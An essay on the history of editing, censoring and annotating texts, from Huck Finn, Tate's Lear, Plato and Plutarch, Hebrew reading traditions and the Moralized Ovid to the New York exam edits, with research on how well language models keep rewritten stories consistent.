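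Replacing the slur with "slave" doesn't work when a Black character is free. Huck's drunken father rages about a visitor from Ohio, a Black college professor who can vote in his home state. He calls the professor "free" followed by the slur, so a uniform substitution would produce "a free slave". Near the end, Tom Sawyer reveals that Miss Watson freed Jim in her will two months earlier. Huck uses the slur when he marvels that Tom took so much trouble to free a man who was already free, and the substitution would produce "to set a free slave free". An editor has to edit such passages one by one, using another word such as "Negro" or "man".

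Even with careful exceptions, replacing the original word loses some of what it conveyed. When Tom learns that Jim is locked up, he shouts that Jim "ain't no slave". In Twain's text, "slave" is a legal term, and Tom is correcting a mistake about Jim's legal status. In a version where everyone has been calling Jim a slave for forty chapters, Tom seems to be objecting to the name as well. The replacement also changes the point of the father's speech. He is furious that a Black man is free, educated and able to vote, and readers need to see that his contempt has nothing to do with slavery.

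### Tate's *King Lear*

Nahum Tate avoided most of these difficulties by changing far more. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the old king divides his kingdom among his daughters according to how well they flatter him. Cordelia, the youngest, refuses, and Lear disinherits her. She marries the king of France, returns with a French army to rescue her father, and is hanged in prison. Lear dies with her body in his arms.

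Tate's 1681 version of *King Lear* ends happily. Lear recovers his crown and gives it to Cordelia, who marries Edgar, the wronged son of the Earl of Gloucester. If Tate had changed only the last scene, the audience would have had no reason to expect the marriage, because in Shakespeare's play Edgar and Cordelia never speak to each other and she already has a husband.

Tate therefore started from the first scene. His one expedient, he explained in his dedication, was a love between Edgar and Cordelia that ran "through the whole" play. His Cordelia answers her father coldly on purpose, hoping that losing her dowry will save her from marrying the Duke of Burgundy. Tate removed the king of France, which leaves her free to marry Edgar at the end. This also removed the French army, so Tate replaced it with a rising at home. Edgar's disguise as a mad beggar, which in Shakespeare only saves his own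 life, now also lets him stay in the country and protect Cordelia.

The calculation about missed passages hardly applies to a rewriting like Tate's. He did not have to find every line that depended on Cordelia's death, because he was choosing afresh which of Shakespeare's lines to keep. He could still have contradicted himself, but mainly where he kept old speeches in new situations. His rewriting also removed the unjust deaths that make *King Lear* a tragedy. Audiences accepted the change for a long time, and Tate's version, or something close to it, remained the one staged in England into the nineteenth century.

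### Whether language models do better

Like Matthew, a language model can slip back into the original text, even though it can reread a whole story in seconds and does not get tired. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) includes a very short story about Kimmy, who flies to Paris with her classmates and has a wonderful time. In the altered version, her plane crashes into the ocean and everyone on board dies, and the task is to adjust the ending. A version of the open model Olmo, fine-tuned on examples of such rewrites, repeated the original ending word for word. Kimmy still goes shopping, visits historical sites and is described as "very excited", although she has died in the crash. A human writer given the same task wrote an ending in which her parents plan her funeral.

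The way models learn helps explain this. *DTO* (2026) observes that the changes in such rewriting tasks are usually very small and confined to a few places, and that conventionally trained models tend to miss them. Most words in a correct rewrite match the original, so a model trained to predict them can score well by copying.

Larger models copy less blindly, but they still miss consequences that the text only implies. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) measured this by changing one fact in each of a set of artificial scientific papers, such as the size of a dataset, and asking models to revise everything that followed from it. On average, about 16 sentences per paper depended on the changed fact. Some repeated the number, so "215 documents" had to become "80 documents". Others only implied it, for instance by calling the collection "neither tiny nor sprawling".

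The models corrected almost all the sentences that repeated the number or used a standard label for it. On sentences that only implied the number, the best of five systems, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, corrected 70.5 percent, and the weakest corrected 14.8 percent. In the Herod example, his title is like the first kind of sentence and his grief is like the second. A typical paper had four of the harder sentences. If the misses were independent, even the best system would leave at least one outdated claim in about three papers out of four. The true share of such papers may be a little lower, because Kruthof's scoring sometimes gave no credit for deleting a sentence when that was the right answer.

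These were scientific papers, and fiction could be easier or harder. A story has more events that follow from one another, but the passages that depend on a changed event are also more dramatic than a phrase about the size of a dataset. A model may detect a contradiction about whether the heroine is dead more readily than an adjective that no longer fits.

In the closest test for fiction, *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) deliberately patched stories. They divided old fairy tales, myths and other short stories into three acts each. A model picked a fact from the first act that mattered moderately to the plot, then rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that each story contradicted its own beginning. At least three people checked each result and confirmed about 70 percent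 of the contradictions. The final test had 207 patched stories and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words.

Models then had to decide whether each story contained a contradiction. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, was right 76 percent of the time, the same as a group of undergraduate English majors who judged a sample of 50 stories. OpenAI's o1 reached about 70 percent and GPT-4o 64 percent. On longer stories, averaging 2,703 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56 percent and o1 led with 61. Giving the reasoning models more time to think helped little or not at all in most cases. The models sometimes flagged a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale as a contradiction, while the students mostly overlooked details.

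Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what a model can detect now. The study's second experiment bears more directly on editing. Ahuja and colleagues had models summarize fairy tales or retell them in a modern setting, then used their best detector to look for contradictions. In the summary test, it flagged 31 percent of the original tales and at least 45 percent of the summaries. In the retelling test, it flagged 14 percent of the originals, 27 percent of the retellings by the most consistent model and 53 percent of those by the least consistent.

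The detector made mistakes, as its flags on the originals suggest, so these figures are best read as comparisons. The result for retellings is more reliable than the other because those originals were all short, and the detector did worse on long texts. The examples also show two familiar kinds of error. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon gives chase while asleep, much as David turns up at Rabbah in Chronicles without having travelled there. In some modern retellings, a horse still talks to its owner and nobody is surprised, because the models changed the setting without changing what the characters find normal.

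### Longer stories and newer models

Tests from 2026 use much longer texts, though the models write stories rather than alter existing ones. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to search the results for contradictions. GPT-5 had the fewest, about 0.11 per 10,000 words, or roughly one contradiction for every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52 per 10,000 words. Most errors concerned factual details or the order of events, and the number of errors grew roughly in line with a story's length. Models did worst when starting from only a minimal plot and better when continuing, expanding or completing existing material.

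These low numbers depend heavily on how thoroughly the judge checks for contradictions. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used a modified version of the same test on newer models and found far more contradictions. GPT-5.6 Luna, writing a story of about 10,000 words in one go, produced 8.0 contradictions per 10,000 words, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 9.3. That is about seventy times the rate for GPT-5 in the earlier study. Models have surely not become seventy times worse, so comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons between studies.

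Wan and Chen also found that a judge misses a larger share of a story's errors as the story gets very long. For an early version of their system, the measured error rate fell by about 40 percent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount again at 100,000, although the writing had not improved. They therefore had the judge check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before and report only the contradictions that surface there. Without this correction, a long story can seem more consistent than a short one. *ConWriter* (2026) likewise found that some models had a lower error rate at 12,000 words than at 3,000, and warns against concluding that longer stories are easier to write.

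Repeated editing by a model can also introduce errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had 19 models carry out long series of edits on documents from 52 professional fields, including computer code and music notation. After 20 rounds, even the leading models of the time had damaged an average of 25 percent of the content. The errors were few but severe, and the models gave no sign of them. An editor who uses a model to soften a novel one objection at a time could lose parts of the book that nobody objected to. A developer who has a model rewrite training documents in several passes would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

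One remedy is to keep a separate record of the story's facts. In Wan and Chen's system, the model updates a list after each chapter, recording where the characters are, what they know, what has happened, and which promises to the reader are still unfulfilled. It consults the list before writing the next chapter and can look up earlier passages. This reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's contradictions from 9.3 to 6.4 per 10,000 words. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 8.0 to 6.8, but a plain running summary reduced them slightly more, to 6.7. With the list, consistency did not get noticeably worse as stories grew to 100,000 words.

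*StoryState* (2026) applies the same idea to editing illustrated storybooks. If a user gives the character Lily green eyes, the system updates her entry in a character sheet, regenerates only the affected pages, and then checks them against the sheet. A similar entry for Herod, listing his title and his opinion of John, would have helped Matthew keep those details consistent.

Such a record must be complete to be useful, and for an old story someone must first extract it from the text, including everything the author only implied. Kruthof found that Claude Opus edited worse when asked to write a short plan first. Its score on the implied sentences dropped from 70.5 to 55.5 percent. He offers several possible reasons without choosing among them. One is that the model made an incorrect list of sentences to change and then followed it.

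## Keeping the text and adding a comment

An editor who only adds a comment to a story creates no new contradictions in it. The plot, the characters' reasons, and the wrong choice that the editor wants readers to avoid all remain. But readers still see everything the editor disapproves of, so the comment has to change how they interpret it. Developers who insert safety comments into AI training text likewise depend on the comments to change what a model learns from that text.

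The Greek writers Plato and Plutarch set out the main arguments for and against censoring poetry. Plato has Socrates propose that a city censor its poets. Plutarch, an essayist who lived more than four centuries later, wanted fathers to let their sons read the poets and teach them how to judge what they read. Both writers discuss several of the same passages of Homer, so their advice is easy to compare.

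### Plato's case for censorship

In books 2 and 3 of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates plans the education of the soldiers who will guard an ideal city. He starts with the stories that mothers and nurses tell, because small children take whatever impression adults want to stamp on them. He would reject most of the existing stories. Hesiod tells how the god Cronos took revenge on his father, Uranus, and Socrates would keep that story from the young even if it were true. If it had to be told, he would allow only a very small audience, sworn to secrecy, who had first sacrificed a huge animal that was almost impossible to get.

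He also considers keeping such stories and explaining them. Some Greeks already read the quarrels of the gods as allegories, in which each god or event stands for something else. Socrates bans the quarrels "either wrought in allegory or without allegory", because the young cannot tell which stories are allegories, and the opinions they form at that age are very hard to change. This is his best argument against adding comments, since a child can follow a story about a god who throws his son out of heaven long before understanding an explanation of it.

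His other arguments apply to older listeners too. People forgive their own misdeeds more easily if they believe that gods and heroes did the same, and a young man who punished his father could say he was following the greatest of the gods. Later philosophers tried to rescue the myths by explaining away the immoral parts. In a note on this passage, Shorey quotes Augustine's reply that worshippers pay more attention to what Jupiter did than to what Plato taught.

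Socrates also worries about performance. He argues that someone who recites a speech in character is imitating the speaker, and that imitations kept up from youth turn into habits, so the guardians should know about bad people but never play them. This argument applies fairly directly to language models, which learn to produce the villain's lines as well as the narrator's. Socrates doesn't excuse a passage for being well written either, and he wants future soldiers to hear Homer's lines about the misery of the dead even less because they are good poetry.

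Instead of cutting a story, he sometimes lets the poet keep it and add what amounts to a gloss inside the poem. A poet may describe the sufferings of Niobe, whose children the gods killed, and may even call them the work of a god, provided he adds that the god was just and that the punishment did the sufferers good.

The weakest part of the case is that Socrates, like Thomas Bowdler, tends to judge a line without looking at what surrounds it. He calls Achilles greedy for accepting gifts from Agamemnon, the Greek commander, although Shorey points out that Homer's Achilles is indifferent to them. He also objects when Achilles promises a dead friend the hair vowed to a river god, but the vow depended on Achilles coming home, and by now he knows he will not.

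### Plutarch's lessons in reading

Plutarch's *Quomodo adolescens poetas audire debeat* ("How a young man should listen to poets"), read here in Frank Cole Babbitt's 1927 translation, is an essay for a friend who, like Plutarch, has a son old enough to read poetry. Plutarch doubts that keeping such boys away from poetry is possible, or even useful. He recalls the mythical king Lycurgus, who tore up the vines because people were getting drunk and violent, when he could have brought spring water nearer to mix with the wine. Plutarch compares poetry to the wine and philosophy to the water.

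A boy should first learn that poets tell many lies, some on purpose because invented stories please people more than the truth does. If a description of the underworld frightens him, he can remind himself of this.

The boy then learns to separate good imitation from good conduct. People enjoy a picture of a lizard because it is a good likeness, without finding the lizard beautiful. In the same way, a wicked speech can suit a wicked character, as when Euripides has the power-hungry Eteocles say that if a man must do wrong, he had best do it for a kingdom. Plutarch compares such speeches to the boots of a lame man, Damonidas, who prayed when they were stolen that they would fit the thief's feet. They were poor boots, but they fitted their owner. The boy should admire how well the words fit Eteocles and condemn what they recommend.

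Poets often hint that they disapprove of a character, and Plutarch teaches the boy to look for these hints. In the *Iliad*, Achilles calls Agamemnon a drunkard with the eyes of a dog. Socrates bans the line because it is insolent to a commander. Plutarch notes that just before it Homer describes Achilles as still angry, so a reader should not expect good sense from him. The hint may also come later. Socrates bans the scene in which Hera seduces Zeus to distract him from the war. Plutarch reads on to the next book, where Zeus threatens her for it, and concludes that affection won by trickery soon turns to anger. When people complained about the impious hero of Euripides's play *Ixion*, Euripides is said to have answered that he did not let Ixion leave the stage before fastening him to the wheel.

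If the poet gives no hint, the teacher can answer the bad passage with another by the same poet. Euripides writes in one place that the gods defeat people by trickery, and in another, "If gods do aught that's base, they are no gods." If the poet never contradicts himself, the teacher can quote someone else. Sophocles wrote that only people initiated into certain secret rites would have a life after death worth having. The philosopher Diogenes asked whether Pataecion, a robber, would then fare better than the great general Epaminondas, just because he was an initiate.

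When a passage can be read in two ways, Plutarch asks the boy to consider the motive. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus is pleased to see his wife Penelope coax presents out of the men who want to marry her. Plutarch considers him little better than a pimp if he is glad of the profit, but finds his pleasure reasonable if he is glad because the suitors will now feel safe and be easier to defeat. Plutarch doesn't say which reading is right. The boy learns that the same act can deserve blame or approval depending on the motive, which he could not learn from an edition that left the scene out.

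Plutarch objects to comments that ignore the story. Some interpreters said that Homer's tale of the adultery of Ares and Aphrodite was really about the planets Mars and Venus, whose meeting in the sky supposedly foretold the birth of children conceived in adultery. Others took Hera's preparations for seducing Zeus to mean that air becomes purer as it approaches fire. Plutarch accuses them of forcibly distorting the stories when Homer himself had supplied better explanations.

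Plutarch's own readings were not always stricter. When Homer blames Zeus for human suffering, Plutarch often takes "Zeus" to mean fate or fortune, but when a line reflects well on Zeus, he takes it to mean the god. His choice seems to depend more on what he wants boys to believe than on the poem. He also warns against clever excuses for bad actions, but when Agamemnon appears to have let a rich man off military service in return for a mare, Plutarch agrees with Aristotle that a good mare was worth more than such a coward.

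### Answering a line with another line

Plutarch lets the teacher rewrite the poet's lines as a last resort, and he cites philosophers who did so. In a play by Euripides, a character asks, "What's shameful if its doer think not so?" The line caused an uproar in the theatre at Athens, and the philosopher Antisthenes at once countered with a line of his own: "A shame's a shame, though one think so or no." Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, altered two lines in which Sophocles wrote that anyone who goes to deal with a king becomes his slave, even if he arrives a free man. In Zeno's version, the man is not a slave if he arrives free, by which Zeno meant free in spirit. His successor Cleanthes turned a couplet praising money as a way to help friends and pay for a cure into one about spending it on prostitutes and ruining one's health.

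Plutarch treats the new lines as rejoinders, which a boy hears along with the originals. Antisthenes's line would make little sense to anyone who had not just heard Euripides's. Used in this way, a rewritten line is a very short gloss, and because it is in verse it is probably easier to remember than a lecture. Babbitt remarks that such rewriting seems "a weak subterfuge" to modern readers, and it would be one if a teacher passed off the new line as the poet's.

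Plutarch also gives an example of a harmful cut. In the *Iliad*, the old soldier Phoenix tries to persuade Achilles to give up his anger. He confesses that he once quarreled with his father over his father's concubine and planned to kill him, but a god stopped him by reminding him what people would say. According to Plutarch, the scholar Aristarchus removed these lines "through fear". Plutarch thinks they belong there, because Phoenix is showing Achilles what an angry man may be ready to do. Editors have printed the lines since 1711 because Plutarch quoted them, but no manuscript of Homer contains them, so they may never have been part of the text.

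If the lines are genuine, the cut removed the part of the speech that matters most to a moralist. Phoenix can warn Achilles about anger with some authority because he nearly committed murder himself. If the confession stays in, a teacher can condemn the plan and praise the change of heart, and students can judge both.

Plutarch also makes a strong argument that removing a few lines of Homer would not keep a boy from admiring the rich and dreading death, because his mother, nurses, father and tutors all do. He needs practice in disagreeing with such opinions, and he can get it by reading poetry. Plato could answer that his city would control the nurses as well, but an ordinary father could not control them.

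Plato and Plutarch also had different readers in mind. Plato's argument is most convincing for small children, who hear a story before they can question it, while Plutarch was writing about boys nearly ready for philosophy. The difference in age does not settle the whole disagreement, because Socrates wants to keep some stories from adults as well. Plutarch offers no evidence that boys taught by his method behaved better, and the method requires a patient teacher who knows a lot of poetry by heart.

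### Writing one word and saying another

In the Hebrew Bible, coarse words stay in the written text, but the person reading aloud in the synagogue says a polite word instead. Scholars call the written form the *ketiv* and the spoken form the *qere*. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, states the rule, and Sefaria's *The Five Dirty Words You Can't Read in Tanach Plus Other Profanity* quotes it with examples. One is a curse in Deuteronomy 28, which says that a man will become engaged to a woman and another man will rape her. The reader says that the other man will "lie with" her.

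Hornkohl (2023), in *The Historical Depth of the Tiberian Reading Tradition of Biblical Hebrew*, lists seventeen such substitutions. Nearly all concern excrement, tumours or haemorrhoids, and rape in war. He thinks the written words are older and dates most of the spoken ones to the Second Temple period, which ended in AD 70.

In Hebrew, as in English, one person lies "with" another, but the reader has to fit the polite verb into the grammar of the verb it replaces, so the result is roughly "another man will lie her". Hornkohl found no other place in the Bible where this verb takes an object in that way. A listener who knows Hebrew well could therefore notice the substitution, and anyone who looks at the scroll can see the original word.

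Under Jewish law, according to Sefaria's *Parashat Ki Tavo*, a scribe who wrote the polite word for the haemorrhoids of Deuteronomy 28 into a Torah scroll would make the whole scroll invalid. The precaution was sensible, because spoken euphemisms did get into other copies. The Samaritan version of Deuteronomy has the polite verb in the text itself, followed by "with", so the grammar is correct and a reader with no other version would have little reason to suspect a change. The Great Isaiah Scroll, one of the Dead Sea Scrolls, also has the polite verb in a verse about rape, though it keeps the coarse words for excrement and urine in a later chapter.

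A polite word can also defeat the purpose of a passage. In 2 Kings 10, the Israelites demolish the temple of the god Baal and turn the site into a latrine. People reading the passage aloud say a milder word for "latrine". Brand notes, in an outline of the Talmud's discussion, that Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korha objected to this and wanted the coarse word read because it expresses contempt for the idol.

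In ancient synagogues, a translator rendered the Hebrew reading for people who did not understand it. The rabbis handled some whole episodes differently, having them read but not translated. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Sensitive Sections of Tanakh*, a lesson from an Israeli religious academy, goes through these passages. One reports that Jacob's son Reuben lay with his father's concubine, and another gives Aaron's excuse for making the golden calf, that he threw gold into the fire and a calf came out, which people might take as proof that the idol had real power. Withholding the translation kept the text intact, but for people who did not know Hebrew it worked much like a cut.

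They did have the story of Judah and Tamar translated, although it is at least as embarrassing. Judah makes his widowed daughter-in-law pregnant without recognizing her, and he is about to have her executed for it when she proves that he is the father. He then publicly admits that she is innocent. The reason given in the Talmud is that the confession is to his credit, and nobody could admire it without hearing what he had done.

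The rabbis also restricted comments. A congregation was to silence anyone who explained the Bible's laws against incest figuratively. The Talmud's example is someone who explains the law against uncovering the nakedness of one's father or mother as a ban on revealing their embarrassing secrets. The advice is good, but it isn't what the law means, and a congregation that accepted this reading would no longer hear the law as a ban on incest.

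### The Moralized Ovid

The Moralized Ovid (*Ovide moralisé*) relies on figurative comments of this kind. Its anonymous author translated Ovid's *Metamorphoses* into French verse in the early fourteenth century. Baylor University's *Ovide Moralisé Prologue Video* describes the author as probably a Franciscan confessor at court. Ovid's poem is a long Latin collection of myths, many of them about lust and revenge, in which people turn into animals, plants or stones. The French poet added explanations, most of them Christian, to the stories.

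In his prologue, translated in *The Medieval French Ovide moralisé* (2023), he defends the work in two ways. He says that books show evil so that readers can guard against it, and that the tales seem false but contain hidden truth. Plutarch would have accepted the first defence, under which a cruel god remains a warning. The second lets a cruel god stand for something holy, which is much closer to the allegorical readings about planets and purified air.

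The poet also had a theological difficulty. *L'Ovide moralisé du XIVe siècle* (Possamaï-Pérez, 2014) explains that the Church Fathers allowed spiritual meanings only for the Bible, whose literal meaning they held to be true. The poet therefore often began by giving a myth a believable literal meaning. In Ovid, Jupiter takes the shape of a bull to carry off Europa. In the poet's explanation, Jupiter is a king of Crete who took her away in a ship with a bull painted on it. The poet could then go on to the Christian meaning. He used this step less often in the second half of the work, perhaps because he thought his readers no longer needed it.

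The French poet altered some stories to fit their Christian meanings. In Ovid, the young hunter Actaeon enters a cave in a sacred wood and sees the goddess Diana bathing. She turns him into a stag, and his own hounds kill him. The French poet wanted Actaeon to represent Christ, so Actaeon could not seem like a man who spies on women. The poet explains five times that Actaeon stopped hunting because of heat and tiredness. He also removes the cave, so that Actaeon comes upon Diana by accident in a river that crosses his path. Diana represents the Trinity, which Christ sees naked because he knows its whole truth, so the poet leaves out her short dress and loose hair. Even after these changes, it is hard to see how her anger fits the Christian reading.

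The poet had thus changed the story to fit his comment, although the point of adding a comment is to leave the story unchanged. Possamaï-Pérez finds that he is faithful to Ovid on the whole, and that his changes are so slight that they are hard to notice without comparing the two texts. French poets of the next two centuries took Ovid's stories from his version without realizing that some details had changed. Not all his changes were meant to fit a moral. Feimer's *Medea in Ovid's Metamorphoses and the Ovide Moralisé* shows that he also added material where he found Ovid's account lacking.

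*Métamorphose des Métamorphoses*, an article on a later reworking of the poem, names two scholars who praise the literary quality of the explanations. The explanations may also have helped Ovid's work survive. About twenty manuscripts of the French poem exist, and Possamaï-Pérez suggests that without it, Renaissance scholars might have had less desire to return to the Latin. She compares Ovid's poem to the Roman arena at Nîmes, which survived so well because it had a church inside it, while the people of Rome took stone from the Colosseum for other buildings. Her suggestion is hard to prove, but a Christian meaning did give Christian readers a reason to copy a pagan book.

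Readers can also easily skip a comment that follows a story, just as curious readers could turn straight to the appendix where some editors of the classics put the obscene passages. Later writers could drop the comment altogether. The facsimile catalogue entry *Moralized Ovid* describes a Burgundian prose version that replaced the French poet's Christian allegories with a historical and mythological approach. William Caxton, the first English printer, translated that version in the fifteenth century as *The Booke of Ovyde Named Methamorphose* (edited by Richard Moll in 2013), so his readers got the stories without the allegories.

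## How readers noticed that a text had been edited

French poets borrowed stories from the Moralized Ovid for two centuries without realizing that its author had altered some of them. Other readers have noticed edits, usually in one of five ways: the editor told them, the editor left marks on the page, the story stopped making sense, another copy had different words, or the text lacked something they had good reason to expect. An editor can choose whether to announce or mark a change, and can avoid most inconsistencies by working carefully, but cannot control which other books readers own or how well they know the author.

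### Editors who announced their cuts

The Bowdlers and the Lambs admitted in their prefaces that they had left things out. One editor of Martial went further and printed the offending poems together at the back of the book.

Schools wanted to teach Martial despite his obscenity. Ferber (2022), in *Commenting on a Purged Model*, finds that Jesuits in southern Germany used his epigrams in lessons from 1590 on. In 1599 one of them, Matthäus Rader, published a purged edition intended mainly for schools.

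Byron made fun of such editions in *Don Juan*, a comic poem whose first canto he finished in 1818. Juan's mother wants him to have a strictly moral education, so his tutors give him the best expurgated edition of Martial. Its learned editors have removed the grosser poems from the main text but, out of pity for the mutilated poet, have printed them all together in an appendix, "Which saves, in fact, the trouble of an index".

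Byron added a note that begins "Fact!" and says that such an edition exists, or once did. A later editor, in Standard Ebooks' *Endnotes*, identified it as the Delphin Martial, from the series made for the heir of Louis XIV, in an Amsterdam printing of 1701. The obscene epigrams fill pages 2 to 56 of its appendix, and a Latin remark says they are included so that certain hard-to-please people will not find anything missing. Cageweb's *Epigrammatum libros XV interpretatione et notis illustravit*, a library catalogue entry, gives the Delphin editor's name as Vincentius Collesso. Other catalogues spell it differently, and he published nothing else.

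The appendix served scholars, who wanted all of Martial, but the boys had the same book. Martial wrote 1,561 epigrams, and a boy with an ordinary complete edition would have had to search through the Latin for the obscene ones. Collesso's appendix put them together in 55 pages.

The Catholic Church published its cuts in separate books. Its Index of Prohibited Books banned whole works, and its expurgation lists named passages that owners and printers had to delete from books they could otherwise keep. Anyone with an expurgation list could find the deleted passages in an older copy. Protestants saw the value of this early. The University of Limerick's *‘… through these words comes opinions into the world’* describes a list the Church issued at Antwerp in 1571, which someone in Germany pirated in 1586 for Protestant buyers.

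Thomas James, the first head of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used the Index to decide what to collect. He reasoned that any book Rome had troubled to condemn was important enough to read, according to *The Index of Prohibited Books*, Reading Religion's review of Robin Vose's history of the Index. James's own publications support this account. His *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis* (1627) combined the banned books and the expurgated editions in one alphabetical list, designed, according to its Latin title, for the Bodleian and its curators. In *A manuduction, or introduction vnto diuinitie* (1625), he set out to refute Catholics from Catholic writings, and he printed a special mark beside each passage taken from the expurgation lists. He evidently expected the passages Rome wanted to delete to be useful to a Protestant.

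The Index was far from complete as a buying guide. The censors suppressed Ovid but overlooked a great deal of erotic poetry, and different countries could list the same book a century apart. James could use it to find books that had worried the censors, but they had missed others that were equally important.

### Asterisks and dashes

Some editors left a visible gap without announcing it. The classics blog Laudator Temporis Acti (2018) reproduces two facing pages from an edition of Martial published in Barcelona in 1949. One epigram is printed in full in Latin, with three asterisks in place of the translation. This kept the poem from readers who didn't know Latin, much as the rabbis left some Bible stories untranslated in the synagogue, but those readers could see that something was missing. They might well have imagined worse than Martial wrote. The blogger finds the poem not very obscene,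 and a standard English edition had translated it in 1919.

Line numbers can reveal a cut. If an editor removes six lines from a poem but keeps the original numbering, the numbers might jump from 40 to 47, and a reader can tell how many lines are missing.

Printers in eighteenth-century England replaced letters in names with dashes, hoping that readers would still recognize the names. Parliament prohibited reports of its debates until 1771, but from 1738 the *Gentleman's Magazine* printed them as debates in the senate of "Magna Lilliputia", a name borrowed from *Gulliver's Travels*. It gave the speakers false names or cut letters from the middle of their real ones. Sir Robert Walpole, the prime minister, became "Sir R——t W——le". Anyone who followed politics could identify him from the remaining letters, while the printer could still claim that he had named nobody. Writers also used dashes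 to avoid libel suits, and sometimes as a courtesy to a person of rank.

Some readers have objected that marking out a passage draws attention to it. The men in Emily Dickinson's Shakespeare group proposed going through every copy and marking out anything questionable. Yarn relates that the women refused, saying that they did not want those passages emphasized and that they intended to read everything.

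### The New York exams

For years, New York State's test makers altered literary passages in the English exams that high school students had to pass to graduate, so that no student would feel uncomfortable during the test. They did not announce the changes or ask the original writers, whose names still appeared on the passages. *The Elderly Man and the Sea?* (Kleinfield, 2002), a front-page story in the *New York Times*, explains how Jeanne Heifetz, a weaver from Brooklyn and a former fact checker, discovered the changes.

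Heifetz began by checking a passage that one exam attributed to a speech by the writer Anne Lamott. She knew Lamott's work and doubted that the words came from a speech, so she looked in her copy of Lamott's book *Bird by Bird*. The passage was there, but the exam's version lacked several words, including the line "She's gay!" The wrong attribution had made her suspicious, but she found the edit only by comparing the two versions. A language model trained on the original also has a second copy in a sense, though it may not make the comparison.

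Heifetz made her second discovery when she noticed that a passage on another exam mentioned neither Jews nor Gentiles, although it came from a memoir by Isaac Bashevis Singer, who wrote mostly about Jewish life in Poland. She checked the book and found that "Most Jewish women" had been changed to "Most women", and that the line "Jews are Jews and Gentiles are Gentiles" had been removed.

A missing subject is good evidence of editing only if the author seldom leaves it out. Suppose that one in twenty passages of that length from Singer's memoir mentions neither group, and that the exam's editors always removed any mention of either. An edited passage is then twenty times as likely as an untouched one to mention neither. But if another writer mentioned them in only one passage out of ten, nine out of ten of that writer's untouched passages would also contain no mention, so the absence would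 be almost no evidence of editing. Heifetz could notice the gap because she knew what Singer usually wrote about, though she needed the book to be sure.

Heifetz then checked ten exams from three years. Kleinfield reports that they contained 30 passages, with significant changes in 19 and minor ones in four. Zehr (2002), in *Stung by Criticism for Altering Texts, N.Y. Changes Policy*, counts 26 prose selections, with significant changes in 20 and minor ones in four. Four of Kleinfield's 30 passages were poems, which the state had not changed, so the two counts seem to differ by only one passage. Heifetz found only one ellipsis marking an omission in all ten exams.

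A few of the edits left visible traces, though none as obvious as David's unexplained arrival at Rabbah or Herod's misplaced grief. A passage by the educator John Holt explained why Suzuki violin teaching differs between Japan and the United States. The editors cut some of the reasons but kept the questions about the differences. A careful student could have noticed that the passage no longer fully answered the questions, but during an exam most students would probably assume they had read too quickly.

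Other passages still made sense but had lost their point. In Chekhov's story "The Upheaval", a rich woman who has lost a brooch has all her servants strip-searched. The exam left out the search and then required an essay on human dignity. Annie Dillard's memoir describes her childhood visits to a library in a Black part of town, where she was almost the only white visitor. The exam left out the references to race, which were the reason for telling the story.

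Many of the smaller changes left no trace. The exam quoted the UN secretary general, Kofi Annan, praising "fine California seafood" when he had also praised the wine. A "fat" boy became "heavy", and a mother and daughter who "went out to a bar" simply "went out". These changes read naturally, so a student would have needed the original to notice them. The authors knew the originals, and one had complained to the state shortly before Heifetz's findings became public.

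### Whether a ban attracts readers

The best evidence on what readers do when they learn of censorship comes from libraries. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) covers loans in 38 US states from January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and public libraries were removing many books, often about race, gender or sexuality. It focuses on the 25 titles that libraries had banned most often, each more than five times.

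Because borrowing also rises and falls with the seasons, the researchers compared the 25 banned books with 349 others that had circulated about as much beforehand but dealt with different subjects. They tracked loans from four months before a title's first ban to six months after it. The change in loans was 0.113 greater for the banned books than for the comparison books on a logarithmic scale, which means that the bans raised loans by about 12 percent (e^0.113 ≈ 1.12). Comparisons with books on the same subjects as the banned ones gave increases of between 10 and 13 percent.

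The true increase in demand may have been larger, because libraries could lend only the copies they had. Loans also rose by about 11 percent in states where no library had banned anything. In Seattle, where borrowing records included age groups, children appeared to be among the new readers.

The increase seems to have come mainly from publicity. Of the 468 banned books in the sample, the 443 outside the top 25 showed no clear effect. Among the top 25, loans rose by about 25 percent for authors who had written fewer books and not at all for more established authors. Books that many people saw mentioned on Twitter also gained much more than the rest. People probably learned through the bans about books they had never heard of. If they had simply wanted whatever a library forbade, the established authors should have gained too.

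The study does not show that book bans fail in the places that impose them. The data covered whole states, so the researchers could not see what happened in the school or town that removed a book. They also warn that a national ban might work differently, because readers could no longer borrow the book from the next district.

A laboratory experiment can separate the effects of censorship from those of publicity more cleanly. In 1973 the psychologists Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold told students that they would not hear a speech because someone had censored it. This made the students want to hear it more and moved their opinions towards the speaker's position. Psychologists usually explain this as reactance, a tendency to want something more when someone takes away the freedom to have it. The experiment measured what students wanted and thought just after the news, but not whether people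 would go on to borrow and read a censored book.

In both studies, people knew that someone had restricted the works. There is much less evidence about silent edits. Readers can't be curious about a forbidden passage until someone exposes the edit. They might then look up the original or merely think less of the editor. The New York case offers only a few interviews on this point. Kathleen Klaus, who had taken the exam that January, told Zehr that the editors "extract all the emotion and passion from these passages". Another student, Sara Rosen, thought that they were "trying to protect you from growing up in general". Zehr does not report that either student later read the books.

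### Declared edits and discovered ones

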